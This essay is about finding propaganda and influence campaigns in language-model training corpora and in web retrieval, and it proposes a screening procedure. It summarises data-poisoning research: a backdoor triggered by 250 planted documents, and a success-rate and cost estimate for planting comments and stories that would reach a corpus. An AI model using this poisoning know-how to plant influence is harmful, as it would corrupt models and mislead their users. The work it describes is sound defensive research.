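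Many of the documents Brandizzi found may have come from ordinary newspapers. He counted 3,783 documents from 2013, nine years before the Pravda network began, so his list must have included unrelated sites. About a third of the documents he found were in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers with Pravda in their names, which a good quality filter should keep. He estimated that only 2.68% of the documents he found were hardcore propaganda, which would be about 53,000 of the nearly 2 million from 2024.

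### State media from 136 countries

The largest of the three audits also relied on web addresses. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, October 2026) introduced WorldStateMedia, a collection of 118 million articles from state media. The researchers started from State Media Monitor, a database that rates how far governments control media companies. They used a language model to generate possible web addresses for the outlets, and people checked the results, which gave 1,183 addresses. The researchers then extracted every page with a matching domain from two filtered training corpora, the English FineWeb and its multilingual companion FineWeb-2.

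The figure of 118 million includes duplicates, because FineWeb removes them only within each crawl. Removing them across the whole collection would leave 58 million. Li and colleagues use the larger number because a model trained on these corpora would also train on the duplicates.

Outlets whose governments control their editorial decisions supplied about 0.14% of the English pages in the corpus in 2013 and about 0.18% in 2025, after a peak of about 0.36% in early 2017. Their share of English state media pages rose much more, from 39% to 93%, while state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. "State media" here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC.

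Much of the recent rise in the controlled outlets' share came from the loss of independent broadcasters' pages. From 2024, these broadcasters increasingly blocked crawlers, and the number of their pages fell to a fraction of what it had been, while the controlled outlets mostly remained. Relabelling also contributed, because State Media Monitor reclassified the US agency that runs Voice of America as controlled in 2025, and Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

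State media makes up a larger share of pages in languages with little other text online. It accounts for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages, although these figures include some pages from independent outlets. The share is 1.0% for Russian and 0.2% for Chinese.

The researchers couldn't tell what an article claimed from its domain, so they also examined the content of 269,001 Russian and Ukrainian articles. Russian outlets had published 215,984 of these in English, and Ukrainian outlets only 4,066. On most subjects related to Crimea, at least 95% of the facts extracted from the English articles came from Russian outlets. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. A domain search can therefore give narrative researchers a well-labelled collection to study, but they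 need other methods to identify the narratives in it.

### What web addresses and text matching miss

The choice of method can greatly change the estimate for Chinese text. Waight and colleagues matched 1.64% of Chinese documents by their wording, about eight times the 0.2% that Li and colleagues found by domain. The figures are not directly comparable because the two teams used different corpora and source lists. However, only 12% of the wording matches came from known government or news domains, which is also about 0.2% of the Chinese documents. The two figures are this close partly by luck, but they still suggest that most official wording in Chinese reaches a corpus through websites outside those domains.

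| | Matching web addresses | Matching five-grams |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | Copies on other sites, hidden fronts, new or abandoned domains, documents with no address | Rewritten or translated text, and anything absent from the reference text |
| Wrongly includes | Football reports and weather on a state broadcaster's site, and unrelated sites with similar names | Critics who quote official statements, and standard phrases that anyone might use |
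| Needs | A current list of domains | A large collection of known articles |

Searching a corpus by domain can miss propaganda. Two of the five datasets in CulturaX lack reliable web addresses, which leaves about a quarter of the Chinese documents out of any such search. Li and colleagues listed the domains that outlets use now, so they may have missed pages from before an outlet moved. NewsGuard notes that the Pravda network keeps adding domains, so a blocklist for it soon goes out of date.

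Text matching would work better on a new domain as long as the network kept copying known articles. It would fail against CopyCop, which uses language models to reword everything it publishes. Using both methods would catch more, but they would still miss a reworded article on an unlisted site.

### Training and retrieval

Many news stories about propaganda in chatbots don't distinguish between training and retrieval. Training on a text changes the numbers inside a model, and the effect remains after the original page has disappeared. In retrieval, a chatbot searches the web while answering a question and reads the pages it finds. This doesn't change the model, so a page removed from the search results no longer influences later answers.

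The date of a claim can help show whether a chatbot got it from training data or from a web search. One of NewsGuard's test questions was whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. A chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its audit on 6 March. Two weeks is far too short for the article to be crawled and used in a new round of pretraining, so the chatbot must have found it by searching. For older claims, a researcher can switch off web search and ask again.

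Retrieved articles can strongly affect a model's answers. Li and colleagues gave four models articles from state media and asked them which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. They measured accuracy as agreement with Wikipedia. Across 16 combinations of model and source, state media reduced accuracy in eight, raised it in two and made little difference in six. Wikipedia articles raised it in seven of eight combinations, which is expected because Wikipedia was also the answer key.

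The models' answers also varied more between languages when each question came with articles from the country where people speak that language. The variation was greatest with the English-language articles that governments aim at foreigners. Pooling articles from all the countries involved in a dispute made answers more consistent, though not more accurate. The four models, including GPT-4o and a small Llama model, are now old, and newer ones may weigh sources better.

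DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found Wikipedia articles that cited Pravda pages. Developers often train models on Wikipedia, so a Pravda claim could reach a model through those articles even if the developer had blocked every Pravda domain.

### Does the Pravda network change chatbot answers?

NewsGuard's audit is the main source for the view that the Pravda network influences chatbots' answers. Its analysts tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. They presented each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. Seven chatbots cited Pravda articles, and 56 answers linked to one.

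Those figures don't show how much the network itself influenced the chatbots. Of the roughly 151 answers that repeated a false claim, at least 95 had no link to Pravda, although two of the chatbots never cite sources. The network copies its stories from elsewhere, so a chatbot could have found the same claim in the original. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a general warning to be careful.

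The most direct reply to NewsGuard is *LLMs grooming or data voids?* by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review in 2025. They criticise NewsGuard for not releasing all its prompts and for using some designed to get around safety filters. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four did both.

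The researchers attribute the Pravda citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. None of the answers to the three questions about famous claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, cited Pravda. All 34 citations came in answers about obscure claims, including one about 13 supposed Pentagon laboratories in Armenia. The researchers argue that if the network had broadly influenced the models, they would have cited its sites for the famous claims too.

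This is good evidence against the more alarming versions of the theory, but data voids do not really rule out manipulation, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids whether or not it targets them. An article in Lawfare argues that both accidental exposure and deliberate grooming contribute. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids, but think the Pravda network republishes too indiscriminately to be doing so.

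The breakdown by chatbot complicates both accounts. Copilot produced 28 of the 34 Pravda citations. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 false answers, but it never cited a Pravda site and showed no sign of using the network's pages. Gemini also changed its answers more often than the others when the researchers repeated a question, so some of its errors may have been guesses.

Part of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from how the questions were worded. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which assumes that he did, while Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had. Truth Social was never available in Ukraine. Search results also change. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) reported that ChatGPT and Copilot dismissed this claim and the one about the Azov fighters in a quick retest in November 2025, which its article calls anecdotal.

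The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, using claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely mention. About 70% of each model's answers repeated the claim, including answers that attributed it to Russia or rebutted it. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%.

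One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the question ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

| Test | Questions | Answers | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 15 claims, including leading questions and requests for misinformation | 450 | 33% repeated |
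| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral questions, three of them on famous claims | 416 | 5% supported |
| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 128 per model | 20% and 34% presented as true |

The rates depend so much on the choice of questions that none of them describes what an ordinary user would see. In all the tests, chatbots with web search were vulnerable on obscure subjects, but there is much less evidence that the Pravda network is responsible. For example, some of the sources Claude used to answer GDI's questions were TASS and Sputnik, Russian state outlets that publish under their own names.

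GDI also tried blocking 191 sites. Claude's search results included listed sites for 30 of 34 matched answers without the block, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, the test could have missed a real effect. The claims may also have been on sites outside the list, as one would expect of stories that spread by copying.

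These chatbot tests show what happens when a model can read the web. None of them measured training, so they neither confirm nor rule out the lasting changes that DFRLab worries about.

### The study of 250 poisoned documents

DFRLab supports its warning about training with a study that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and hid a small number of poisoned documents in the training text. Each of these contained some ordinary text, then a rare trigger phrase, then random words. The study is often cited as proof that 250 documents can corrupt a model, but the researchers showed something narrower.

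After training, the models wrote gibberish whenever the trigger phrase appeared and behaved normally otherwise. About 250 documents were enough to cause this in models of every size. For the largest model, those documents made up about 420,000 of roughly 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training text, which would take more documents for larger models because they train on more text.

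The result is a good reason not to dismiss propaganda just because it makes up a tiny share of a corpus, but it doesn't show that 250 articles can change what a model says about Ukraine. The trigger phrase occurred only in the poisoned documents, so no other text taught the model a different response. An article about Ukraine competes with many others on the same subject. Writing gibberish is also much simpler than defending a political claim.

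DFRLab describes the study's models as very large and highly capable, but DFRLab's own test used a model about 31 times the size of the largest of them. The study doesn't establish whether 250 documents would also work on a model that size. The experiment by Waight and colleagues is closer to propaganda, since it used real articles and measured the model's answers to political questions. It used 6,400 documents rather than 250, and they came last in the model's training.

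A claim in a data void, a topic that few sources cover, may be the closest equivalent to a trigger phrase in ordinary text. If only one network has written about a particular laboratory in Armenia, a few hundred copies of its article could be all that a model learns about the laboratory. None of these studies tested this possibility.

### Starting from a known source

All three audits depended on earlier work that had identified the source. Waight and colleagues used leaked directives and the articles in an official app. DFRLab relied on CheckFirst's database and on published investigations of Doppelgänger and Glassbridge. Li and colleagues used a directory of state media. Each team could then measure how much of that material a corpus contained, but none found a previously unknown campaign.

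Brandizzi also compared the embeddings of the pages he had found with phrases typical of Russian propaganda, such as "liberation of Donbas", and sorted the pages into 17 narrative clusters. But he had chosen both the domains and the phrases beforehand, so he too could find only variations on what he already expected.

Such a search misses propaganda that has not yet been identified, such as the covert posts about data centres. Before OpenAI identified the accounts behind them, the posts were not on any list of propaganda sources or in any collection of reference text, so all three audits would have missed any copies in a training corpus.

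## Which methods work on training text about AI

A campaign leaves the most evidence on a social network, less in an archive of crawled pages, and the least in the final training text. The table compares eight kinds of evidence across these three stages.

| Evidence | On the platform or live website | In the raw crawl | In a cleaned corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Profile and past posts; the platform also has login records | A user name, if the page displays one | Usually gone |
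| Posting time | Often exact to the second | Date of the crawler's visit, and any date displayed on the page | Crawl date, and sometimes the displayed date |
| Domain | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Links | Yes | Yes | Mostly gone |
| Server address | Anyone can look up the current one | The address at the time of the visit | Depends on the corpus |
| Tracking codes | In the page's code | In the page's code | Gone |
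| Wording | Complete | Complete, except for text that scripts load and the ends of very long pages | Main text of pages that passed the filters |
| Number of copies | A platform can count them exactly | As many as the crawler found | Often one per group, sometimes with a count |

A tracking code is an identifier that a site owner puts in a page to collect visitor statistics or advertising income. Two supposedly unrelated sites with the same code probably have the same owner, or at least the same web designer.

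Common Crawl's documentation supports the middle column. *Navigating the WARC file format* (Merity, 2014) prints the raw record of one page, which has the time of the visit, the web address and the server's IP address, followed by the page's code. The record also has a joke header inviting programmers who notice it to apply for a job at Automattic, a web company. An odd header like this can show that two sites share a supplier, which is weaker evidence than a shared tracking code.

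A developer who starts from Common Crawl's plain-text files gets only the words, the web address and the date, without links or tracking codes. According to Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024), the archive also cuts off very long pages. The limit was 1 MiB until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since then, so comments at the bottom of a long page may be missing.

Cleaned corpora differ in what they keep. According to the *FineWeb Datasheet*, each document in FineWeb has its text, web address, crawl date and the name of the raw archive file it came from, but no server address, links or scripts. The developers also masked email addresses in the text, so an auditor can't see when two sites list the same contact email. DCLM Team's *DCLM-baseline*, a corpus of 3 billion documents, does keep the server address.

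An auditor can use the name of the archive file to find the raw record of any FineWeb document and recover the server address, links and tracking codes. This doesn't work for copies that deduplication removed, because the corpus no longer lists them.

### Counting copies before removing them

When building FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues kept one randomly chosen document from each group of duplicates. The surviving copy of a campaign article could therefore be from a respectable site that reprinted it. Developers have to screen before deduplication or save a record of the documents removed.

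A count of duplicates alone doesn't show how many sites published a text. In *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) deduplicated each language across almost 100 Common Crawl releases and stored the number of documents in each group of duplicates. A count of 90 could mean that 90 sites published an article or that the crawler visited one page 90 times. Repeat visits are very common. When the FineWeb developers tried keeping only one document per web address, they lost 71.5% of 20 trillion tokens, even though they had already deduplicated each release separately.

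It would be better to save each copy's group, domain, crawl date and server address. At 8 bytes each for the group and domain and 4 each for the date and address, that is 24 bytes per copy, or about 305 gigabytes for the 12.7 billion documents that entered the MinHash stage for *Olmo 3*. FineWeb2 takes up 20 terabytes, so storage is no obstacle. Existing software already does part of this, since the *Fine PT-PT Web* version can keep every copy and label its group.

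Copy counts also depend on whether deduplication comes before or after quality filtering. The FineWeb2 developers deduplicated first, so their counts include copies on pages that later failed the filters. The FineWeb developers filtered first, so if half of a campaign's sites fail the quality filter, a count made during deduplication will make the campaign look half its real size.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested this on text planted to change a model's beliefs in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. About two-thirds of the claims survived the rewriting, but in different wording, so a developer who screens only the rewritten text can't match copies or recover templates.

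### Copy matching and template recovery

Copy matching carries over best because it needs only the text itself. The audit of Chinese state media showed that shared five-grams can find known text in a training corpus. The method can work even after deduplication, because deduplication is incomplete. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which describes the DCLM-baseline dataset, reports that many near-duplicates remained after deduplication, with no apparent harm to the models.

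Comments are harder to match than articles. Graf and colleagues found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. They simulated a campaign by replacing real comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words. A 38-word comment has 34 five-grams, and a 1,000-word page has 996. If two otherwise unrelated 1,000-word pages carry the same comment, their cosine similarity is about 34/996, or 0.03, far below the cut-off of 0.2 that the Chinese audit used. This probably explains why deduplicating whole documents removed none of the planted comments.

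The remedy is to search for repeated passages instead of similar pages. The Olmo 3 developers did this in their last deduplication step. Their software uses a suffix array, which sorts every position in the text by the words that follow, so that repeated passages end up next to each other. Their software deleted the repeats, but similar software could list each repeated passage with the domains where it appears. They divided the corpus into 56 portions and searched each separately, so anyone looking for influence campaigns would also need to search for passages that repeat across portions.

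Template recovery also works well on training text. Deduplication weakens it less than it weakens any other method here, because many versions of a template remain in the cleaned corpus. The main drawback is having to sort through legitimate templates, such as product listings and legal notices, which make up a far larger share of a web corpus than of the tweets and escort advertisements used in the earlier tests.

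### Clustering

Clustering doesn't need account data or dates, and it can still group reworded texts. It takes a lot of compute on a whole corpus but is manageable on only the text about AI. It works less well on claims about AI than on news, because those claims often lack the names and places that link news texts to each other.

Two filtering rules from news research need changing for deduplicated training text. Hanley and colleagues dropped clusters that one site dominated. In a deduplicated corpus, this rule could remove a campaign that ran on many sites, because deduplication may have deleted the copies from all but one. An analyst should apply it only with a full list of the copies, including the deleted ones. A minimum cluster size could remove a campaign for the same reason.

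Even a perfect cluster would show only that many pages tell the same story. An analyst has to look at who published the pages and when to find evidence of coordination.

### Spread tracing

Tracing a story from site to site loses most of its value without publication dates. Crawl dates are the obvious substitute, but they only show that a page existed by a certain day. Suppose site B copies an article from site A one day later, and the crawler reaches each page at a random moment in the 30 days after publication. The crawl dates will then put A first with probability

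1 − 29² / (2 × 30²) ≈ 0.53

which is barely better than tossing a coin. If B publishes 15 days after A, the figure rises to 0.88. Crawl dates can therefore help with stories that spread over months but not with those that spread over days. An algorithm such as NETINF would mostly learn the crawler's schedule.

Two methods can partly establish when text was published. Many news sites put the publication date in the web address, although an operator can backdate it. An analyst can also compare successive visits to the same page. If a passage is missing in May and present in June, it appeared between those visits. Graf and colleagues propose using this comparison to find pages with new comments, and suggest treating those pages as riskier. But ordinary readers also add comments, so the comparison is more useful for dating text than for judging how risky it is.

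### Coordination networks

On a platform, analysts link accounts that repeatedly share the same items within seconds of each other. A crawl lacks precise times, so they would have to rely on rarity alone, linking domains that repeatedly carry the same rare passages, links or images. Two sites that share 50 passages found nowhere else are worth investigating, whereas 50 shared wire stories probably just mean that both sites subscribe to the same agency.

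Domains are a reasonable substitute for accounts when an operator runs its own websites, as Metric Media's 338 supposed local news sites showed. Domains work badly for covert posts or comments on shared sites, because a blogging platform may have a million authors on one domain, and a single commenter may post on a thousand domains.

Writing style might help identify comments from influence operations. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, had small language models write political messages in the voice of invented characters. The character shaped the output more than the choice of model did, and Olejnik argues that defenders can detect this consistency. A raw forum page keeps a conversation together, so an analyst could look for several user names that argue in the same voice. But sincere members of one movement also sound alike, and cleaning the text often removes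 the user names.

### Attribution

Attributing a campaign from a cleaned corpus is almost impossible. The raw crawl can supply leads, such as a server address that dozens of sites shared in 2024, even after the sites have closed. But analysts still need registration records, platform data or leaked documents to name an actor. OpenAI linked the campaign about data centres to China through what its users typed into ChatGPT and how they connected to it, neither of which appears in any web page. A text corpus also leaves out the comic strips that made up part of the campaign.

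### A proposed screening procedure

The following proposed procedure combines the methods that also work on training text. Researchers have tested some of its steps separately, but no published study seems to have run them together on a training corpus. The procedure starts from the extracted text before deduplication and rewriting, with every document linked to its raw record.

1. Select text about AI. The nearest tested tool is the word list of Tice and colleagues. It catches any document with a strong term such as "OpenAI" or "Skynet", and any that combines a word such as "robot" with one such as "kills".
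2. Match the selected text against known campaigns, using shared passages and lists of domains. Both methods have worked on real corpora, as the audits by Waight and colleagues and by Li and colleagues showed.
3. Recover templates from what remains, and set aside product listings, legal notices and other forms that express no opinion. Researchers have tested the software on tweets and advertisements, but its error rate on web pages is unknown.
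4. Cluster the rest by story and separate opposing stances. This works well on news and remains largely untested on general claims about AI.
5. For each large or unusual group, list the domains and fetch the raw records. Look for sites that present themselves as independent but share a server, a tracking code or a set of rare links. Investigators do this by hand for a few dozen sites, and nobody seems to have measured how well it works on thousands of clusters.
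6. Send the strongest cases to analysts, who can look for evidence outside the crawl.

The first step, searching for listed terms, limits every step after it. Tice and colleagues adjusted their list until it caught all 230 documents about hostile machines in a set of 529 that they had labelled by hand. Because they tuned it on those documents, its recall on other text is unknown. They also expected it to be too imprecise for commercial training. One of the most frequent matches was "Transformers", which can mean a type of neural network, electrical equipment or a line of toy robots. An article about data centres and household bills might contain none of the listed terms, so the list would need extra words for each narrative of interest.

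The fifth step requires relatively little data. If the screen produced 10,000 suspicious groups of 50 pages each, the analysts would need 500,000 raw records, or about one page in 4,300 from a single Common Crawl release. Common Crawl publishes an index of its records, so they could fetch those records without reading the whole archive.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the procedure produces 1,000,000 clusters about AI, and 100 of them come from covert campaigns. A test catches 90% of the campaign clusters and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag 90 campaign clusters and 9,999 others, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be correct. If an analyst takes half an hour to check each alarm, checking them all will take nearly three years.

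Running a second, independent test of the same quality on the flagged clusters leaves 81 campaigns and about 100 innocent clusters. Now 45% of the alarms are correct, and the analyst can check them all in about 90 hours. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many covert campaigns about AI a crawl contains. If there were 10 instead of 100, the same two tests would leave 8 campaigns and about 100 false alarms.

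The calculation assumes that an innocent cluster that fails the first test is no more likely than other innocent clusters to fail the second. This is rarely true of real signals, because one ordinary cause can produce several of them. When a newspaper chain publishes an article on 60 local sites, the pages share their wording, server, tracking codes and publication date because one company owns the sites.

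Suppose 1,000 of the 9,999 false alarms come from such chains. A test for shared servers flags all of those and 1% of the rest, which leaves 1,090 innocent clusters alongside the 81 campaigns. Only 7% of the alarms are then correct, although each test has the same error rates as before across the full million. A better second test would look for something the innocent explanation doesn't produce. A newspaper chain normally names its owner on every site, so checking for hidden ownership would clear most of these cases, though someone may have to read the sites.

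### Fiction, marketing and open advocacy

Science fiction will produce some of the densest clusters. Writers have told stories about machines that turn on their makers for more than a century, without coordinating. Hundreds of sites that summarise The Terminator will share names, events and often the studio's description. An analyst could set aside clusters whose characters come from published films and books, but might then miss a campaign that uses Skynet as a metaphor. A developer who cares only about the model's behaviour may not want to set them aside, because a model can learn from a story about a hostile machine whoever wrote it.

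Marketing is deliberately coordinated. A company launching an AI product may send one press release to 300 websites, and all 300 copies will match. The text usually names the company and gives a press contact, so the coordination is open. It is harder to detect when a company secretly pays bloggers to praise its product. Their articles may share only a few claims, all of which may also appear in the public press release, so an analyst can't tell from the text alone whether a blogger was paid or just repeated the release.

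Advocacy groups also hand out model letters and suggested arguments. A residents' association that opposes a data centre and a trade body that supports it may each give its members three paragraphs to post. The members mean what they post, and the group's website often displays the original letter. If the screen finds that letter, the arrangement is no longer hidden, and the posts are a political opinion that many people have chosen to repeat. A screen that flags repetition will find these open campaigns more easily than covert ones, because the organisers of an open campaign have no reason to vary the wording.

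### Stories written for models to learn from

The most awkward cases are people who publish stories about kind AIs and say openly that they want models to learn from them. In the funding proposal *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, Silverbook guessed that a training set might contain a billion words of fiction about AI, with the AI misbehaving in about 70% of it. That would leave 300 million words in which it behaves well. Silverbook estimated that doubling that amount would cost about $7,000, at a few dollars for each AI-written book of 100,000 words.

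Aaron's *Silicon Morality Plays* describes a project that received a $5,000 grant and produced 5,000 novels. Language models retold existing plots, such as The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn, with a helpful AI companion added. About 2,000 of the plot outlines came from chatbots and 3,000 from an online collection. The software added three random story conventions to each outline.

A second public set has 40,000 short stories of about 10,000 words each. *Special Persona Training* describes how they were made. Every story features benevolent beings who demonstrate three principles from Anthropic's written guidance for its models. The setting, form and role vary, so one story might be a folk tale from Song Dynasty China and another a diary from the Great Depression. A placeholder stands for the beings' name, and anyone can replace it with a symbol of their choice. The researchers then trained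 a model on the stories and told it that it was one of these beings.

The first results were mildly positive, but repeating plain statements that the beings are always good seemed to work better than the stories. *Special Persona Training* also raises doubts about the approach itself, because a deployed model might become confused if its developers misled it about what it was.

Other projects invite the public to take part. *Make the future non-human beings deserve* describes a website where anyone can enter a topic and receive an essay or story about AI systems that protect animals. The organisers, CaML and Sentient Futures, put up $5,000 in prizes and planned to offer the collected texts to AI companies. *Aligned AI Role-Model Fiction*, a forum page that collects stories about well-behaved AI, asks writers of new fiction to waive copyright or give everyone permission to train aligned models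 on their work.

From the text alone, these projects look much like covert campaigns. The organisers used language models to write most of the stories from fixed instructions, and software to vary the style. Those behind the animal welfare site also remove common signs of machine writing. Like covert campaigners, the organisers want to influence models through their training data. They disclose this on a project page, but a crawler may collect a story without that page. An analyst who finds such a story in a corpus might see only a machine-written text with a suspiciously tidy moral.

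Organisers who openly seed text could help developers by publishing a register of their stories' web addresses or fingerprints. Developers could match these in the second step of the procedure, then either remove the stories or take them directly from the project and control how many the model sees.

A covert operator could use the same method. At Silverbook's estimated price, the 5 billion tokens of stories that Tice and colleagues added during pretraining would cost around $90,000 to write (at 1.3 tokens per word). The operator would still have to get the stories into a web crawl and past the filters.

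### Measuring recall with planted campaigns

Nobody can calculate how many real campaigns a screen has missed without knowing how many there are. Researchers can instead test the screen on invented campaigns. They would write several kinds about AI, some copied and pasted, some built from templates, some reworded by a language model and some written as comments. They would insert these into a private copy of the raw crawl, run the usual pipeline and the screen, and count what each stage finds. They would delete the planted text before training any model.

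Graf and colleagues built a good model for the first half of this test. They avoided posting on real websites, which could have harmed users, and edited archived pages instead. Their method, called HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities: that a page has comments, that text extraction keeps the planted comment, and that the page then passes the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts on random pages would therefore reach the corpus. An operator would need to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in, which software could automate. The estimate assumes that every page with visible comments would accept one from a stranger. It also comes from a single open pipeline, and a company's private filters might remove more.

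The same figures show the value of screening before filtering. If researchers planted comments on 10,000 pages that have comment sections, about 7,190 would remain after text extraction but only about 395 after filtering, so the earlier screen would have about 18 times as many copies to connect. A test should also report survival and detection separately, so that a campaign deleted by the quality filter isn't counted as one the screen detected.

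A hundred planted campaigns would give a fairly rough estimate of the screen's recall. If it found 90, its true recall on campaigns of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%. The larger uncertainty is whether real operators work the way the planted campaigns assume. One team should write the campaigns and another should run the screen, so that the screeners don't just look for tricks they invented. The 40,000 published stories about benevolent beings could serve as an extra test, because their common recipe is public and the screeners didn't help write them.

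Planted campaigns can't show how often the screen raises false alarms, so people have to read a random sample of the real clusters it flagged and judge which have an innocent explanation. They should also read a sample of unflagged clusters, since some real campaigns may resemble none of the planted ones.

### Deleting text or reducing its weight

The benefit of deleting suspicious text is uncertain. In one experiment, Tice and colleagues removed nearly all discussion of AI from the training text, and the model gave better answers. But when they added stories of well-behaved AI, also removing the discussion improved the answers only slightly more, and most of that extra improvement disappeared after post-training.

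Graf and colleagues planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the increase was only 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the effect. But all these models were tiny by current standards, and a brand preference is easy to unlearn.

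The harm from deletion is easier to predict. Developers of an earlier corpus, C4, dropped every page that contained any word on a list of offensive terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) recounts that the list was originally meant to keep bad words out of a search engine's suggestions, and that it included "sex". The filter would therefore have removed pages about sex discrimination or sex education. Deleting pages that contain phrases typical of a campaign about AI could similarly remove text by people who use those phrases sincerely.

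Blocking whole domains can also remove legitimate sites. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* checked a public list of 4.6 million banned addresses against 832 million pages. It found fewer than 100 domains listed by mistake, but they included pop culture news sites and blogging platforms and accounted for a large part of the blocked pages. The paper found these errors by inspecting every address with more than 4,000 matches, a check that would have missed a small local forum listed by mistake.

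Filtering out political narratives is riskier, because most people who express a campaign's message may have nothing to do with the campaign. If a developer deleted the whole cluster of complaints about data centres and electricity bills because a foreign operator had made the same complaints, the model would lose a view that many Americans hold. The developer would also be deleting criticism of its own industry, which would give outsiders good reason to distrust the decision, even if the developer made it honestly.

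A narrower rule would delete only text that matches an attributed campaign's own articles or sites, and keep independent versions of the claim. If a suspicious group hasn't been attributed to a campaign, a developer could keep one copy of the text and ignore the rest, which would reduce the repetition without removing the opinion.

Ordinary deduplication already does part of this, but some developers then reverse it. In FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues repeated certain documents during training, based on how many copies the crawl had contained and how good the documents seemed, because this improved their models. A campaign that pastes an article on 500 sites could therefore regain some of the volume that deduplication removed. A developer could exclude flagged groups from this repetition with almost no downside, and a sincere author flagged by mistake would lose only the extra repetitions.
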